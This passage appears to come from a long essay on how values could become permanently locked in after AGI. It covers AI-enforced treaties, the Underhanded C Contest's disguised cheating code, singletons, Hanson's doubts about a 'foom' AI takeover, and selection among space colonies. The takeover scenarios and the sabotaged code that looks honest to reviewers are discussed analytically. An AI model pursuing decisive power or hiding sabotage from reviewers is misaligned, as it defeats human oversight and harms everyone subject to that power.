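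The second is that each side may break its promises later. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that country offers to settle for 60 per cent of the disputed resources. The other may refuse, because the resources would strengthen its rival, which could then demand more. One proposed remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum in advance, which it would lose if it broke the agreement.

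AI might provide a stronger remedy. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that groups with conflicting values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes two countries that program all their military and law-enforcement AIs to uphold a treaty and can verify each other's systems.

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI inspectors could have extensive access to secret facilities without leaking what they learned. The essay argues that humanity could gain deliberate control of its long-term future without a single decision-maker, if many factions with different aims together became good enough at foreseeing and preventing outcomes that none of them wanted. This would be harder than central control, because the factions would have to reconcile their preferences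 and predict the effects of their own interactions.

A jointly built enforcer would also be useless if one side had secretly sabotaged it. Assadi cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote code for a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert reviewers while helping one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data the inspection equipment analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a nuclear weapon. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about code might have prevented this, but the two sides could still misunderstand what a proof covered. Neural networks are harder to check than ordinary code, and AI systems built from them may understand one another's workings little better than people understand brains.

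If rivals overcame all these problems, the result might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which includes stable alliances. Assadi treats coordination and world government as separate conditions but admits that the boundary is unclear. He is unsure, for instance, whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But a treaty could be much narrower than a government. It might enforce a single commitment that no power could escape and leave everything else to competition.

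### When defence is much easier than attack

A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors without agreeing with them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. On the continents, farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from land suitable for crops, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. Some Andamanese people still live by hunting and gathering.

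The sea protected the Andamanese until better ships let their rivals cross it. MacAskill notes that castles and trench warfare also favoured defenders only until attackers developed new methods. He thinks more advanced technology could give defenders a lasting advantage, especially if star systems were very hard to capture. The world's powers could then remain in balance indefinitely, and how the stars were first divided would matter a great deal. Giving each star to whoever reached it first would benefit the most powerful groups at the time, while auctioning the stars would benefit the richest.

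Easy defence lets a group keep the resources it has, but doesn't protect its share of the total. Suppose keepers and droppers start with equal resources, and the keepers don't expand while the droppers grow to control a thousand times as much. The keepers have lost nothing and can keep their values forever, but they may no longer count as powerful actors under the definition of lock-in. A group could protect its share by claiming resources first and consuming later, but Assadi doubts that people will necessarily give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

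Each independent territory would also have to control selection among its own members, but failure in one territory need not spread to others. Suppose there are 10,000 territories, and each has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning a commitment in any million years. If their failures are independent, about 3,500 would still hold the commitment after 10 million years. A single world government with the same level of risk would have about a 65 per cent chance of losing it everywhere over that period.

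### MacAskill's other routes to lock-in

Several of MacAskill's other mechanisms could also operate without a single ruler. A country could use AGI to enforce its constitution within its borders, and this would affect the rest of the world if the country kept its share of global power. Leaders who did not age could hold office indefinitely. People could also choose the values of the digital minds they created, and perhaps those of their biological children.

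People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of a doctrine that no evidence would change their mind. Someone else could make themselves want to obey a particular teacher, and want to keep that preference. MacAskill worries that social pressure might make such changes common, even among people who are not extremists.

These methods make values more stable within minds and from one generation to the next, but followers of a less demanding creed could still outgrow a population of believers whose values never change. To prevent that, the believers would need a treaty, a defensive advantage or a world power on their side. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance may well become dominant after AGI, because growth could accelerate so quickly that a small lead would soon become decisive.

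### Hanson's doubts about a takeover

Hanson distinguishes two routes to lock-in, takeover by one immortal power and convergence through competition, and he doubts the first more. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that immortality does not prevent competition. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete intensely.

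Hanson finds only one scenario in the book that might lead to a lasting takeover. In this scenario, often called "foom", an AI improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen. MacAskill partly answers this doubt in his 2025 essay, where a whole country or alliance could become dominant through faster growth and then secure its power in stages. This still requires growth fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one before rivals catch up.

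In his book, MacAskill argues that some institutions should be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, and a "long reflection" that might last centuries before humanity takes any irreversible steps. Hanson objects that an authority powerful enough to enforce such rules could itself impose a single set of values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. Bostrom acknowledges the related danger that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

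### Competition and decay inside a singleton

A singleton would have no external rivals, but its officials, companies and AI systems would still compete for money, hardware and influence. If its constitution prohibited deception but its managers promoted whoever reported the best results, deceivers might gradually take over. Bostrom says that a stable singleton would have to regulate this competition, perhaps by taxing some kinds of mind and banning the most dangerous, so that nobody could overturn its constitution.

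Without outside competition, a singleton might also decay. Assadi cites Hanson, who observes that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to "rot" with age, and that a world government might too. A reader commenting on Hanson's review lists reasons firms decline, including the departure of founders, the loss of valuable knowledge, and complacency. Digital minds could avoid the first two, because founders need never leave and backups could preserve what they knew. Backups would help less with complacency if the founders' methods no longer suited the world around them.

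Even a very inefficient singleton might keep the same values, as long as it could detect and stop its opponents. Assadi quotes Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its leaders would have no evidence that people lived better elsewhere. They could also avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten them.

### Selection at the edge of settled space

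Even a power that controlled the whole Earth could face new rivals if its colonies spread into space and became independent. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines small "seeds" travelling to resource-rich places near other stars. Each seed grows into a colony, which launches seeds of its own. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose strategies sustain the highest average speed. Slower lineages fall behind, so this happens even if the colonists don't value speed for its own sake. Hanson uses this selection effect to predict how long colonists stay in one place, how many seeds they launch and how fast the seeds travel.

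Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but little coordination occurs on larger scales. Selection would be just as powerful in space as in nature if colonies coordinated only locally.

The strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances at a time, so selection has many generations to act on. Crossing the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, in steps of 10 light-years would take about 10,000 generations. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage needs far fewer, about 1,375, to grow from one in a million to half the population.

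Colonisers could avoid most of those generations by launching directly from home. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would copy itself on arrival and send the copies to all the stars in that galaxy. Most colonies would then be only a few generations from the original, so selection would have little time to act. MacAskill thinks the launches might require only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. However, *Space races* notes that this plan was not designed for maximum speed, so competing colonisers might choose a different one.

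### Could distant colonies stay loyal?

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in could survive even if colonies were too far apart to communicate. Shulman made a similar point in 2012. Every expedition would carry the same values, with error correction to preserve them. The colonies might develop different methods, but if two of them met again, they could settle their differences by a procedure the founders had specified.

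Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require them to give the same desire to their descendants. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could delay distant colonisation until it had the technology to do this, since no rival could claim the stars first.

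The risk per colony must also fall fast enough to offset the growing number of colonies. If each wave founded four times as many colonies as the one before, and the risk per colony halved, the expected number of defections would double with every wave.

Millidge expects more divergence, perhaps enough to deter a large mind from sending colonies at all. Finnveden and his co-authors could answer that each colony would take its own supervisors and backups, so it would not need help from home. But if these safeguards slowed colonies down, a colony that abandoned them could claim the next stars first. This danger would be greatest during the first wave of settlement, because once loyal colonies held all the nearby stars, a defector could expand only by attacking a neighbour.

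A singleton that expanded far enough might eventually meet an alien civilisation of equal strength. Hanson expects this in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and his co-authors think it would probably take billions. Lock-in could therefore last long enough to satisfy their definition even if aliens later ended it. After the meeting, the singleton would no longer be the only power, and subsidising its values could again put it at a disadvantage. It could still keep the territory it held if defence was easy.

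In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies. If one institution controlled all the galaxies still within reach at that point, it would never meet another outside rival.
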